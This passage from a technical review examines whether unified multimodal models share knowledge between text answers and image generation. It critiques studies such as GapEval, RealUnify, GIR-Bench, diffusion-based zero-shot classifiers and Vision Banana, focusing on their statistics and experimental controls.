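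Crediting the whole system makes the most sense when no part could have succeeded alone. This may be true of Veo 3's maze solving. Gemini couldn't reliably find the route from the picture, and the generator may need the rewriter to turn "find the cheese" into a clear description of a mouse walking along a corridor. Google could test this by running the same mazes on Veo 3 without the rewriter. The ability would belong to the two together if the score fell sharply, and to the generator if it barely changed.

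## The same question answered in words and in a picture

If a unified multimodal model uses the same knowledge to name the Mother's Day flower and to draw it, success at one should predict success at the other. Researchers test this by asking the model to answer many questions both in words and in a picture, then counting how often it gets both answers right.

Let a be the share of questions a model gets right in text, b the share it gets right in pictures, and J the share it gets right both ways. If the two kinds of answer had nothing to do with each other, J would be about a · b. Whatever the connection, J also has to stay within these limits:

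a + b − 1 ≤ J ≤ the smaller of a and b

If a + b is less than 1, the lower bound on J is 0. When J is well above a · b, success in one form predicts success in the other.

A model with a single shared concept can still score much worse in pictures, because poor drawing lowers b. J can also exceed a · b even without shared knowledge, because some questions are hard for all models. For example, a language model and a separate image generator might both fail on an obscure orchid.

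### The Generative AI Paradox

People can usually judge a picture that they couldn't have painted. *The Generative AI Paradox* (West and colleagues, 2023) proposed that generative models are different, and can produce expert-looking work without a matching ability to understand it. The hypothesis compares models with people on a task t, where g measures generation, u measures understanding and ε is a reasonably large margin:

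if g(human, t) = g(model, t), then u(human, t) − u(model, t) > ε

A person who could generate as well as the model would understand the task much better than the model does. West and colleagues measured understanding in two ways. In the selective test, a model had to pick the correct output from several candidates. In the interrogative test, it had to answer questions about an output that a model had generated.

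The text experiments used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 13 datasets covering dialogue, summarization, common sense and similar tasks. On ten of them, at least one model wrote better answers than people but was worse than people at picking the right answer.

For images, Midjourney drew four pictures per prompt for 100 prompts from each of four collections, and a prompt counted as a success if any of its four pictures matched it. Versions of CLIP then chose between a matching picture and a wrong one. The table shows the results for people and the largest version of OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP.

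| Source of prompts | Midjourney drew a match | People chose correctly | OpenCLIP chose correctly | OpenCLIP, hard pairs only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COCO | 85% | 93% | 82% | 63% |
| PaintSkill | 80% | 99% | 85% | 71% |
| T2I-CompBench | 71% | 97% | 85% | 69% |
| DrawBench | 63% | 100% | 85% | 69% |

In the hard pairs, the wrong picture was a slightly mistaken attempt at the same prompt. On these, OpenCLIP scored closer to chance (50%) than to people, who scored between 86% and 100%. When the wrong picture came from an unrelated prompt, OpenCLIP was almost perfect.

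The interrogative test had 1,871 questions about Midjourney's pictures, such as whether an object was present or what colour it was. People got 96% to 98% right. The best version of BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about images, got 85% to 91%, and Google's chatbot Bard got 56% to 74%.

The image experiments can't show that any one model drew something it failed to understand, because Midjourney did the drawing while other models did the judging. They do show that in 2023 image generators were further ahead of ordinary people than models that read images were. Even that comparison is partly an assumption, since nobody asked people to draw the scenes. The text experiments are better in both respects, but they include an exception. When GPT-4 had to write under strict rules, such as putting a particular word third in a sentence, it was often better at checking its work than at producing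 it.

More recent benchmarks for unified models mostly find the reverse of the paradox, with models answering much better in text than in pictures. These findings don't really conflict, because West and colleagues compared models with people, while the newer benchmarks compare a model's text answers with its own pictures.

### Questions that work both ways

*Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduced GapEval, a set of 646 questions that a model can answer in words or with a picture. Each question has two versions with the same meaning, such as "Who is he?" and "Generate an image of him."

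The questions fall into four categories. World knowledge covers animals, plants, landmarks, instruments, literature and culture. One question is about the animal that cancer researchers often use because it is genetically similar to humans. In numerical perception, the model might see three ducks and two birds, and must describe or draw the scene with the numbers swapped. In instruction following, it must describe or draw a picture after a change, such as removing a fruit knife. Reasoning includes logic problems, exam questions and physical situations, such as the water level in a U-shaped tube when wind blows over one end.

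GPT-5-mini marked every answer right or wrong using a reference answer, and its marks matched people's on 92% of a sample of 200. For world knowledge, its instructions were to fail any picture that looked copied from the reference image.

Most models did clearly better on world knowledge in text than in pictures. BAGEL got 88% right in text and 59% in pictures. FLUX.1-dev, an image generator that can't answer in text, got 57% right in pictures, so BAGEL's language ability gave it little visible advantage there. On other kinds of questions, models sometimes did better in pictures. In instruction following, BAGEL got 76% right in pictures and 59% in text, perhaps because removing a knife from a picture is easier than describing the result well enough for the judge to accept it.

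### How often GPT-Image-1 got both right

GPT-Image-1, an OpenAI image model from 2025, had the smallest overall gap in the study. It answered 95.91% of the world knowledge questions correctly in text, 68.03% in pictures and 66.67% in both. So 98% of the questions it got right in pictures it also got right in text, which sounds like strong evidence of shared knowledge.

It isn't, because nearly all the text answers were correct. With no connection between the two forms, the model would still have got both right 0.9591 × 0.6803 = 65.2% of the time. The limits above put J between 63.9% and 68.0%, so even a perfect connection could have raised J only 2.8 points above 65.2%.

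The percentages are consistent with a set of 147 questions, of which the model got 141 right in text, 100 in pictures and 98 in both. If those counts are right, the comparison depends on the six questions it got wrong in text. It drew two of those correctly, and we would expect about four if success in pictures were independent of success in text. Chance alone would produce two or fewer roughly 9% of the time. When a model gets nearly every question right in one form, there are too few failures to show whether it tends to fail the same questions in both.

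The other categories leave more room:

| Category | Text | Picture | Both | Both, if independent | Possible range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World knowledge | 95.9% | 68.0% | 66.7% | 65.2% | 63.9–68.0% |
| Numerical perception | 25.0% | 10.0% | 7.0% | 2.5% | 0–10.0% |
| Instruction following | 95.7% | 90.4% | 86.2% | 86.6% | 86.2–90.4% |
| Reasoning | 73.0% | 56.1% | 51.0% | 40.9% | 29.1–56.1% |

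On reasoning questions, the accuracy of the text was clearly connected to the accuracy of the picture. The text was right 91% of the time when the picture was right, but only 50% of the time when the picture was wrong. Numerical perception shows the same pattern, although that result is based on only ten correct pictures per hundred questions.

Other models don't show a consistent pattern. BAGEL answered 52.2% of the world knowledge questions correctly in both words and pictures, close to the 51.6% expected if the two abilities were unrelated. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image did so on 59.2%, exactly the expected rate. On the reasoning questions, however, it got only 12.8% right in both forms, below the expected 18.7%. This could happen if some types of question were easy to answer in a picture but hard in words, and others were the opposite. Separate results for each type would show whether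 this is the cause.

### Who wrote the text answers

These comparisons are evidence about a single model only if that model gave both answers, which is doubtful for GPT-Image-1. The caption to a set of examples in Wang and colleagues' paper pairs GPT-5-mini for text with GPT-Image-1 for images. If the main results used the same pair, the difference between 95.91% and 68.03% would be between two models, much like the one between Midjourney and BLIP-2.

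The results table doesn't quite fit this explanation, because it lists GPT-5-mini separately, with a score of 97.28% on world knowledge. But GPT-Image-1's text scores are within two points of GPT-5's in all four categories, so some other OpenAI language model may have written the answers. Neither the paper nor its supplement identifies the source of the answers. GIR-Bench, a related benchmark from 2025, leaves GPT-Image-1's text results blank.

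Gemini 2.5 Flash Image's text answers probably did come from the image model, because it scored 61% on reasoning in text, well below the 77% of the text-only Gemini 2.5 Flash. Researchers can run both the text and image tests themselves on open models such as BAGEL, so those results are safer evidence about unification, even though the models are weaker.

The doubt also applies to the connection in GPT-Image-1's reasoning results, because two separate models would both do worse on hard questions. To rule out difficulty as the explanation, researchers could pair GPT-Image-1's pictures with text answers from an unrelated model, such as Qwen3-VL, and see whether the connection was weaker.

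### What the gap score measures

Wang and colleagues also combined the results into a gap score from 0 to 100, using a method from educational testing called item response theory. It assumes that each model has a hidden ability in each form, and estimates this ability from the results. If θ is a model's ability in text and β is the difficulty of answering in text, the chance of a correct answer is:

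P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

A model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. Pictures have their own θ and β. If Δ is the difference between a model's two abilities, the basic gap is:

G = |Δ| / (1 + |Δ|)

The method's stated purpose was to avoid blaming a model for hard questions. But the formulas in the supplement use one difficulty for all text answers and one for all pictures. The calculation uses each model's totals, so it can't identify which questions were hard.

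The number of questions that a model got right or wrong in both forms comes in afterwards. If s is the share it got right both ways and f the share it got wrong both ways, the final gap G′ is given by:

ln(G′ / (1 − G′)) = ln(G / (1 − G)) + 2(f − s)

The gap therefore shrinks when a model succeeds in both forms and widens when it fails in both. This is a strange choice, since a model that can neither name nor draw the flower is consistent. The published score implies that this step raised GPT-Image-1's gap on numerical perception from about 59 to 84, mainly because the model failed 72% of the questions in both forms. On world knowledge, the step reduced the gap from about 74 to 44.

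So a low gap score partly reflects how good a model is overall. This undermines the supplement's claim that models with lower gap scores do better on GIR-Bench because their abilities are better aligned. Models that get more questions right would tend to do well on both measures even if their abilities were no better aligned.

The scores don't depend much on which model judges them. Replacing GPT-5-mini with Gemini 3 Flash gave very similar scores (correlation 0.97).

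### Teaching a fact to one side

Wang and colleagues then ran a more direct test than counting correct answers by changing what models knew. They trained three open models, Show-o, OmniGen2 and BAGEL, on either questions about pictures or requests for pictures, and tested them on both. If the two abilities use the same knowledge, a fact learned through one should be available to the other.

For *knowledge injection*, they started with about 2,000 obscure landmarks, people and organisms, and kept about 100 that the models couldn't recognise or draw. For *knowledge editing*, they took about 50 pairs of common objects and swapped the names within each pair. A model might learn to call a picture of a microwave oven a rice cooker, or to draw a rice cooker when asked for a microwave oven.

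Editing barely carried over between answers and drawings. Training on questions greatly improved the models' answers, with scores of 0.62 for BAGEL and 0.56 for OmniGen2, but left their drawings almost unchanged. Training Show-o to draw the swapped objects greatly improved its drawings but left its answers almost unchanged. Injection carried over only slightly more. Show-o's answers reached about 80% accuracy after a few thousand training steps, while its drawings took much longer to approach that level.

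This is better evidence of separate knowledge than a gap in test scores, because poor drawing ability can't explain it. Show-o could learn to draw the swapped objects when it was trained to draw them.

But the training also differed in direction, because questions about pictures teach a model to go from a picture to a name, while drawing requires going from a name to a picture. In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that language models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A", even though both are text. Some of the failure in GapEval may come from this reversal rather than from a barrier between words and images. To check, researchers could teach the model in text that microwave ovens are now called rice cookers, and then ask it to draw a rice cooker. Work on modal aphasia and UniSandbox is useful here because it controls more carefully what a model has learned.

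BAGEL's results need extra caution. Training it on only one kind of output destroyed its ability to produce the other, so the researchers mixed in its standard training data for both. They did not do this for the other two models.

### Answers written inside the picture

Drawing a carnation requires more knowledge than writing the word "carnation", because the model has to know what the flower looks like. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Unified Generation and Understanding Models Maintain Semantic Equivalence*, avoided this difference by having models write their picture answers as white text on a black background. They took 2,164 questions from nine text benchmarks and had each model answer in text, answer in a picture, and copy a given answer into a picture.

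The copying test is a good control because it requires the same lettering but no knowledge. Another model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, marked every response from 0 to 5, and the table shows the correctness marks as percentages of the maximum. Qwen-Image took only the picture tests.

| Model | Answer in text | Given answer copied into a picture | Answer in a picture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BAGEL | 77.0% | 11.3% | 0.2% |
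| UniLIP | 84.1% | 4.0% | 0.3% |
| BLIP3-o | 83.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| Qwen-Image | – | 48.4% | 6.5% |

Jiang and colleagues found almost no correlation between a model's scores for copying an answer and its scores for producing the same answer in a picture. They concluded that the models fail because their reasoning doesn't carry over to image generation, and that drawing the letters isn't the main problem.

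The correlation is weak support for this. Most of the models scored close to zero on both picture tests, and scores that barely vary can't correlate much. BLIP3-o couldn't copy an answer it was given, so its failure to write its own isn't evidence about its reasoning. The abstract's description of the models' rendering as strong is true at most of legibility. UniLIP scored 85% for legible lettering when copying, and 4% for writing the correct text.

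A comparison of the averages supports the conclusion better. BAGEL answered correctly in words 77% of the time and could write a given answer in a picture 11.3% of the time, so it should have scored very roughly 9% when answering in pictures, but it scored 0.2%. Qwen-Image, the only model that could copy reasonably well, also fell from 48.4% to 6.5% when it had to work out the answer. Poor lettering therefore doesn't seem to explain the whole drop. The test can't show whether the image side lacked the answer or just misinterpreted the request. The models sometimes copied the question into the picture, which suggests that they treated it as the text to draw.

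### When separate models fail alike

Even models that share no components can have the same weaknesses. *AMVICC* (Basappa, Goel and colleagues, 2026) starts from 300 questions in an older benchmark, MMVP, about pairs of pictures that CLIP encodes similarly but people can easily tell apart. It tests 11 image-reading models on the questions and gives matching prompts to three image generators. For example, a question about which way a dog is facing became a request for a dog in grass looking to the right. People graded the generated pictures, and GPT-4 graded the text answers.

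| Category | Image readers | Image generators |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quantity | 75% | 64% |
| Position and relations | 75% | 70% |
| Orientation and direction | 74% | 73% |
| Written text | 82% | 64% |
| Viewpoint | 78% | 87% |
| Colour and appearance | 88% | 88% |

Both kinds of model had trouble with quantity, position and orientation, and did well on colour, but they differed on written text and viewpoint. Across all nine categories, their average scores have a correlation of 0.42, which could easily be chance with so few categories. The generators' averages are also unreliable, because only three generators were tested and one of them, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, did much worse than the other two.

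Basappa and colleagues wanted to know whether failures at reading and making images come from shared limitations. No model did both tasks, so their design can't show that a model has one faulty concept of "left" that spoils both its answers and its drawings. But the results are a useful warning about GapEval, because if unrelated models struggle with the same things, we should expect some agreement between a unified model's text and pictures even if its two sides share nothing.

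### Solving the problem in words before drawing

A model that can answer a question in text may be able to use that answer in a picture if it writes it down first. *RealUnify* (Shi, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 600 drawing tasks that require knowledge, arithmetic, logic, science or reading computer code. Each model either drew directly from the prompt, or first solved the problem in text and then drew from its own solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro checked the pictures by answering a list of questions about each one.

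Writing the solution first raised BAGEL's score from 32.7% to 47.7%. So BAGEL could solve at least some problems in text that it failed to solve when drawing directly, and it could use the written solution when generating the image. In effect, BAGEL rewrote its own prompt. As with Wan 2.5, some of the gain may come from a clearer description of the scene rather than from the answer itself.

When Gemini 2.5 Pro worked out the solution and GPT-Image-1 drew it, the pair scored 72.7%. This shows that most of the tasks are possible, though Gemini also judged the results and may have favored pictures based on its own solutions. Shi and colleagues concluded that putting both abilities in one model isn't enough to make them work together.

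Li, Li and colleagues (2025) found a smaller benefit from writing first in *GIR-Bench*. They had models draw 300 animals, plants and places, each from a description that didn't name it. For New York's Charging Bull, the prompt described the sculpture that Arturo Di Modica made after the 1987 stock market crash. They scored each drawing by its similarity to real photographs, measured with an image-recognition network called DINOv3. BAGEL scored 0.295 when it drew directly and 0.341 when it reasoned in text first.

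The difference between the benchmarks makes sense given their tasks. If a problem describes four animals, all ducks or dogs, with ten legs in total, the written answer "three ducks and one dog" contains everything the generator needs. The written answer "Charging Bull" helps only if the generator knows what the statue looks like. Li and colleagues checked this by also giving models the name itself, and the models did better with names than with descriptions. The models therefore had some trouble working out the name from the description, in addition to any difficulty with the drawing.

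GIR-Bench also reports a large gap between recognising things and drawing them. BAGEL answered 93.7% of questions about the photographs correctly, while its drawings had a similarity score of 0.295. The two numbers aren't comparable, because a similarity of 0.295 doesn't mean that 29.5% of the drawings were right. The tasks also require different knowledge. A model can recognise a photograph of Charging Bull without knowing who made it or why, but the drawing prompt depends on those facts. GapEval's pairs are better matched because both versions use the same question.

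GapEval also has results that are hard to explain. On world knowledge, it judged 93% of pictures from UniWorld-V1, an open model, to be correct, compared with 68% for GPT-Image-1. In GIR-Bench, UniWorld-V1 scored 0.302 and GPT-Image-1 scored 0.689. GapEval's judge accepted any picture with the right main subject, while GIR-Bench measured a closer resemblance. This difference could have helped UniWorld-V1 in GapEval, but it doesn't explain why GPT-Image-1 did so much worse under the same judge. GPT-Image-1 may have refused to draw some real people, which would count as failure without showing any lack of knowledge, but Wang and colleagues give no figures for refusals.

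### Drawing before answering

Drawing a picture might also help a model work out an answer, as sketching a diagram helps people. RealUnify has 400 questions that test this. Some show a picture cut into shuffled pieces and ask about its contents. Others show digits made of coloured lines, give a series of colour changes, and ask which digit ends up in a certain colour. The rest involve finding small details, or routes through mazes and maps. A model could answer directly, or first generate an image, such as the reassembled picture, and use it to answer.

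Generating an image first made the models' answers worse. Shi and colleagues took this as a sign that the models normally rely on shortcuts in understanding and don't make effective use of their ability to generate. A simpler possible explanation is that the generated images were bad. Someone who reassembles a jigsaw wrongly and then trusts the result may do worse than someone who studies the loose pieces. Researchers could test this by giving the models a correctly reassembled picture. If the answers improved, the problem would be the image generator, and if they didn't, it would be that the models have trouble using even a good picture.

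This result seems to conflict with Sora 2's line puzzles, where the model marked the right meeting point in its drawings far more often than it named it in speech. But Tong and colleagues read the answers from the drawings themselves, whereas the models in RealUnify had to read their own images. Sora's poor spoken answers suggest that it would have struggled with that step too.

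## Using the generator itself to recognise images

The paired tests reveal little about the part of a system that draws, because the text answers came from a different model or from the language side of a unified one. A diffusion model can't write answers, but researchers can use its noise predictions alone to select a caption for a picture from several options. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier* (Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2023) and *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers* (Clark and Jaini, 2023) presented this method at about the same time.

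The method needs no new training. It also doesn't test drawing skill, because the model never has to finish a picture. A generator that draws a pink blob for the Mother's Day prompt might still match a photograph of carnations to the right caption.

### The caption with the smallest error

Suppose a photograph shows a dog chasing a man, and the candidate captions are "a dog chases a man" and "a man chases a dog". The method turns the photograph into a latent z and mixes in random noise ε:

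zₜ = √aₜ · z + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

The number aₜ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as the step number t rises, so a higher t hides more of the photograph. The denoising network then predicts the noise twice, once with each caption. The right caption should make the prediction slightly better, as fitting captions did in training. One attempt is unreliable, so the method repeats this with N combinations of step and noise, and averages the squared errors for each caption c:

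E(c) = (1/N) · Σ ‖εᵢ − f(zᵢ, tᵢ, c)‖²

Here zᵢ is the i-th noisy version of the photograph. The caption with the smallest average error wins.

The justification comes from probability theory. Ideally, we would compare p(x | c), the probability that the model gives to picture x when the caption is c. Nobody can compute this exactly, because it means adding up every path from pure noise to that picture. But diffusion training raises a lower bound on log p(x | c), and the bound is essentially a constant minus a weighted version of the error. Li and colleagues dropped the weights and one small term, then used −E(c) in place of log p(x | c). With equal prior probabilities for the captions, Bayes' rule gives:

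P(cₖ | x) = e^(−E(cₖ)) / Σⱼ e^(−E(cⱼ))

If the scaled errors are 41.0 for "a dog chases a man" and 41.7 for "a man chases a dog", the first caption has a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−0.7)), or about 0.67. The probability depends only on the difference between the errors, so errors of 1.0 and 1.7 would give the same result. Multiplying both errors by ten would raise the probability to 0.999 without changing which caption is chosen. Dropping the weights changes the scale, so the choice of caption is more trustworthy than the probability.

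Classifying one image takes C × N calls to the network, for C captions and N noise samples per caption. For a test set with 37 breeds of cat and dog, 250 samples per breed would take 9,250 calls per photograph. Li and colleagues reduced this to 2,050 by trying every breed 25 times, keeping the best five and trying each of those another 225 times. They also used the same noise for every caption, so that differences in error came from the captions. This took 18 seconds per photograph, but about 1,000 seconds for a photograph from ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories. Clark and Jaini reduced the computation up to a thousandfold with similar shortcuts, but still didn't consider their classifier practical and saw it as a way to study what generators learn.

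### Accuracy on ordinary photographs

Li and colleagues compared Stable Diffusion 2.0 with a small version of CLIP and a large version of OpenCLIP on eight test sets, including these five:

| Test set | Stable Diffusion 2.0 | CLIP (ResNet-50) | OpenCLIP (ViT-H/14) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Food | 77.7% | 81.1% | 92.7% |
| Cat and dog breeds | 87.3% | 85.4% | 94.6% |
| Flowers | 66.3% | 65.9% | 79.9% |
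| ImageNet | 61.4% | 58.2% | 76.8% |
| ObjectNet | 43.4% | 40.0% | 69.2% |

Stable Diffusion beat the small CLIP on seven of the eight sets but lost to OpenCLIP on all eight. It trailed by 15 points on ImageNet and 26 on ObjectNet, so Li and colleagues' description of it as competitive with OpenCLIP is hard to accept. Still, it identified 87.3% of the breeds correctly, where guessing would get only about 3%, so it can recognise them.

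Memorisation is unlikely to explain how Stable Diffusion recognised the test photographs. Li and colleagues checked how many of them would have passed the filters on the model's training data, which removed small and unattractive images. Fewer than 1% of the cat and dog pictures passed, and none of the flowers. The model may have trained on larger copies of some photographs, but it probably hadn't memorised most of them with their labels.

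Clark and Jaini tested an older Stable Diffusion and the low-resolution part of Google's Imagen on 13 datasets. On ImageNet, Imagen scored 62.7% and Stable Diffusion 61.9%. The largest public CLIP scored 75.1%, or 63.4% when given the same 64 × 64 pixel images as Imagen. Imagen was much better at recognising digits in photographs of house numbers, scoring 62.7% to Stable Diffusion's 13.4%. Imagen is also better at generating text in images, so Clark and Jaini suggest that strengths in generation carry over to recognition. Image size probably explains some of this gap, because Stable Diffusion was trained on large images and its ImageNet score fell to 15.5% when Clark and Jaini shrank the images to 32 × 32 pixels.

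The comparisons above mix models with different training data. The fairest comparison uses DiT, a diffusion model trained only on ImageNet that takes a category number in place of a caption. It classified 79.1% of ImageNet pictures correctly, while networks trained to classify ImageNet pictures scored between 70.3% and 81.2%. So a network can learn visual categories about as well by generating pictures as by classifying them, although this result does not measure understanding of language.

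### Shape, texture and word order

People shown a picture of a cat with the texture of elephant skin still see a cat, but many image classifiers label it an elephant. Clark and Jaini tested models on such pictures and counted how often each one labelled the picture by its shape. Imagen did so 84.4% of the time, Stable Diffusion 72.5% and CLIP 51.6%. Imagen may have benefited from using small pictures, which blur fine texture, but Stable Diffusion used 512 × 512 pixels and still beat CLIP by 21 points.

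They also tested attribute binding, which means connecting a property such as colour to the right object. Each computer-drawn picture showed two objects, and the model chose between two captions, so guessing would score 50%.

| Difference between the captions | Imagen | Stable Diffusion | CLIP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A colour in the picture, or an absent one | 96% | 85% | 94% |
| Both objects named, colours swapped | 100% | 85% | 54% |
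| Both objects named, sizes swapped | 99% | 63% | 52% |
| Both objects named, positions swapped | 74% | 49% | 50% |
| One object named, with its own or the other's colour | 73% | 59% | 53% |

CLIP could identify which colours were present but could not match them to objects. Imagen could do both when the caption described both objects, although part of its advantage may come from its text encoder, T5. When the caption named only one object, Imagen often chose the colour of the larger object, even if the caption named the smaller one. Clark and Jaini suggest that a caption containing the colour of a large area helps the network remove noise from that area, even if the caption assigns the colour to the wrong object.

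Li and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion on Winoground, a benchmark of caption pairs that use the same words in a different order, such as "there is a mug in some grass" and "there is some grass in a mug". A model passes an item only if it matches both captions to the right pictures, so guessing scores 25%. Stable Diffusion scored 38.5%, OpenCLIP 33.0% and people 89.5%. On captions that swapped verbs, adjectives or prepositions, Stable Diffusion scored 29.2%, barely above chance.

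This version of Stable Diffusion uses OpenCLIP's text encoder, so Li and colleagues attribute its lead to better connections between words and pictures. The test also used no prompt rewriter, so it separates the effects of the components much better than the video studies do. But the encoder may still have supplied the word order. Stable Diffusion uses a separate vector for each token, which could preserve word order better than OpenCLIP's single vector for the whole caption.

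The lead is also small, at 22 of Winoground's 400 examples. It shrank to two percentage points (36% versus 34%) when *Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply* (Jeong, Uselis and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with 30 noise levels per caption.

### Pictures the model made itself

Jeong and colleagues extended the comparison to ten benchmarks with 33 tasks. The diffusion models did well on position and about as well as CLIP on complex attributes, but worse on recognising objects and counting. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, the best generator of the three they tested, averaged 39%, compared with 43% for the older versions.

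The researchers suspected that the benchmark pictures differed too much from the glossy, centred images the newer model produces. To test this, they had each model draw GenEval prompts, and three people removed every picture that didn't clearly match its prompt. Each model then had to choose the original prompt from a list of alternatives. For example, a picture of a parking meter to the left of a teddy bear came with the options "left of", "right of", "above" and "below". The table gives the results for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. The last column shows how often the model had drawn the prompt correctly, calculated from the number of pictures that passed the check.

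| Task | Recognised in its own pictures | Recognised in Stable Diffusion 2.0's pictures | Drew correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two objects | 98% | 78% | 77% |
| Colours of two objects | 98% | 60% | 63% |
| Counting | 96% | 68% | 72% |
| Position | 94% | 45% | 28% |

The model drew the requested position in 28% of its attempts, but picked the right position word for 94% of the pictures where it had succeeded. It seems to have knowledge of position that it often fails to use when drawing.

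The test is circular, however, because the model made each picture by removing noise under one prompt, and that prompt may give a low error for the picture whatever it shows. Jeong and colleagues reply that accuracy was higher on the correct pictures than on the full set, so the models weren't just choosing the prompt that had produced the picture. But that prompt could still have influenced their choices. The incorrect pictures would make a better test. If the model put the meter on the right when asked for the left, and then chose "left of" for the result, it would be detecting the prompt rather than the position. The low score on another model's pictures is also a reason for concern, though only 19 pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.0 passed the position check.

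Some noise levels are more informative than others. With very little noise, the network relies on the picture rather than the caption, and with too much noise, hardly any of the picture is left. Jeong and colleagues used 5% of a benchmark's labelled examples to learn a weight for each noise level, and another 5% to check the weights. On one colour-binding task, this raised Stable Diffusion 3 Medium's score from 63% to 98%. The weights followed a cubic curve, whose four adjustable numbers can't hold much knowledge about colours and shapes, so most of that knowledge must already have been in the generator.

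A more dramatic result in the same study is less trustworthy. Reweighting raised the model's accuracy on positions in other models' pictures from 33% to 95%, but this time it used 100 adjustable weights and at most 19 pictures per set, with no separate pictures for testing.

### What else lowers the error

The error adds up over the whole picture, so large areas count for more than small ones. Suppose a wrong caption raises the error by 10% in the area it misdescribes. If that area fills 40% of the picture, the total rises by about 4%, but if it fills 4%, the total rises by only 0.4%. In *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?*, Fathi, Ayar and colleagues (2026) found this kind of weakness in Stable Diffusion 2, which relied much more than OpenCLIP on object size and word order, and lost far more accuracy when they changed the background behind an object.

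They also mapped where the errors occurred. In a picture of a carrot and an aubergine, most of the error from prompts about the carrot's colour was on the aubergine. When they asked the model to reconstruct a picture of a table and a round clock from a prompt for "a square table", square shapes appeared on the clock. The model therefore makes the same mistake in recognition and drawing, which is good evidence that the two share some mechanisms.

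Fathi and colleagues report that Stable Diffusion attached properties to the wrong object less often than OpenCLIP did. But Stable Diffusion was close to chance on size and temperature, where OpenCLIP was usually wrong. It chose the correct property 53% of the time on size and 49% on temperature, and the other object's property the rest of the time. On materials, Stable Diffusion was right 8% of the time and OpenCLIP 26%, which contradicts the paper's statement that Stable Diffusion was more accurate in every category.

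The list of captions limits all of these tests, just as the list of options limits a test on viewers, and the model will pick a caption even if none fits. Naming an object without a list would be harder because it would require searching all possible captions. But carefully chosen captions can make the test informative. Researchers could show the model a carnation and a flower that people rarely give, and ask it to match them to "a flower commonly gifted on Mother's Day" and "a flower that nobody gives on Mother's Day". Success with many such pairs would be hard to explain by loose association, although the text encoder might still account for most of that success.

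### Generators adapted to vision tasks

Another approach is to train the generator further, so that it answers questions about a picture by making a new one. Gabeur, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners*, did this with Google's Nano Banana Pro and called the result Vision Banana. For segmentation, which means marking the pixels that belong to an object, a user can ask Vision Banana to mark a skateboard in pure yellow. A simple program can then find the yellow pixels in the new picture.

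For distance, Vision Banana uses a colour code. A point d metres from the camera gets the value:

v = 1 − 1 / (1 + d/10)²

v is 0.17 at one metre and 0.75 at ten metres, so nearby objects get more of the scale. Each value of v corresponds to one colour on a path from black to white, and a program can turn the colours back into metres.

| Task | Vision Banana | Specialist |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Segmenting street scenes (overlap) | 69.9 | 65.2 (SAM 3) |
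| Segmenting an object from a description (overlap) | 73.8 | 73.4 (SAM 3 with Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Distance (share of points within a factor of 1.25) | 92.9% | 91.8% (Depth Anything 3) |

None of these systems had trained on the benchmarks' training pictures for the two segmentation tasks. On a third task, separating individual objects of one kind, Vision Banana scored 47.5 and SAM 3 scored 54.1, but SAM 3 had trained on data from that benchmark. A Gemini model also helped Vision Banana on this task by first checking whether the object was in the picture.

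Vision Banana has to draw the outline itself, as Veo 3 did when it coloured the objects in photographs, so the task requires more than choosing a caption.

### Revealed or taught

Gabeur and colleagues argue that Nano Banana Pro already had these abilities and that the extra training only "unlocked" them. Two facts support this view. The vision examples were a small share of the training mix, and the model still made pictures about as well as before. But they don't say how many examples there were, and a small share of a very large mix can still be many examples. Google's models had also labelled the photographs used for segmentation, so the training could have passed on those models' skill. A proper control would give the same vision training to a network that had never learned to generate pictures.

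In *Open Vision Banana*, Jadon, Pariza and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to FLUX.2 Klein, an open generator. They tested it on ReasonSeg, a benchmark that asks for things indirectly, such as "the place where piano players should sit". The table shows overlap scores for the smaller version of the generator, with the original requests and after Gemma 4, a language model, had made them explicit.

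| FLUX.2 Klein | Original request | Explicit request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before vision training | 18.5 | 24.1 |
| After vision training | 41.2 | 67.9 |

Much of the success after training depended on Gemma 4 interpreting the request. The vision training was also extensive enough to teach a new skill. It ran for 100,000 steps with 192 examples each, or about 19 million examples counting repeats, and changed all the weights of the denoising network.

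The result for the larger Google model is different. Jadon and colleagues cite a score of 70.2 for Nano Banana Pro on the original requests without any vision training, compared with 79.3 for Vision Banana on requests rewritten by Gemini. It is therefore fair to say that most of Vision Banana's ability on this benchmark was "unlocked". But that ability may not have come from learning to draw. Nano Banana Pro is a closed product from the Gemini family, and a language model inside it may have interpreted the requests.

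FLUX.2 Klein's low starting score may also understate its ability to recognise objects, because a model can find the right object and still fail by painting it the wrong colour. Even after the vision training, this was a common error on a test with 80 kinds of object. The larger version of Klein averaged 38.7 on single attempts, but reached 53.0 when Jadon and colleagues ran it 90 times with different colour codes and took a majority vote. The vote didn't use the correct answers, so the higher score means the model had often found the objects but mixed up the colours.

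The noise-prediction test avoids this problem because it doesn't require the model to follow a colour code. Running it on FLUX.2 Klein before and after the vision training would show whether the training made the model better at recognising the objects or mainly taught it how to present its answers.

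## Experiments that control what the model has learnt

Many of the doubts about earlier tests come from not knowing what a model was trained on. A good picture of a carnation could come from a stored photograph, a caption that gave away the answer or a real grasp of the description, and outsiders usually can't tell which. Some researchers avoid this problem by inventing a person, a word or a small world of moving balls, training a model on examples they made themselves, and testing it on cases they left out of the training.

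### Film posters drawn and described

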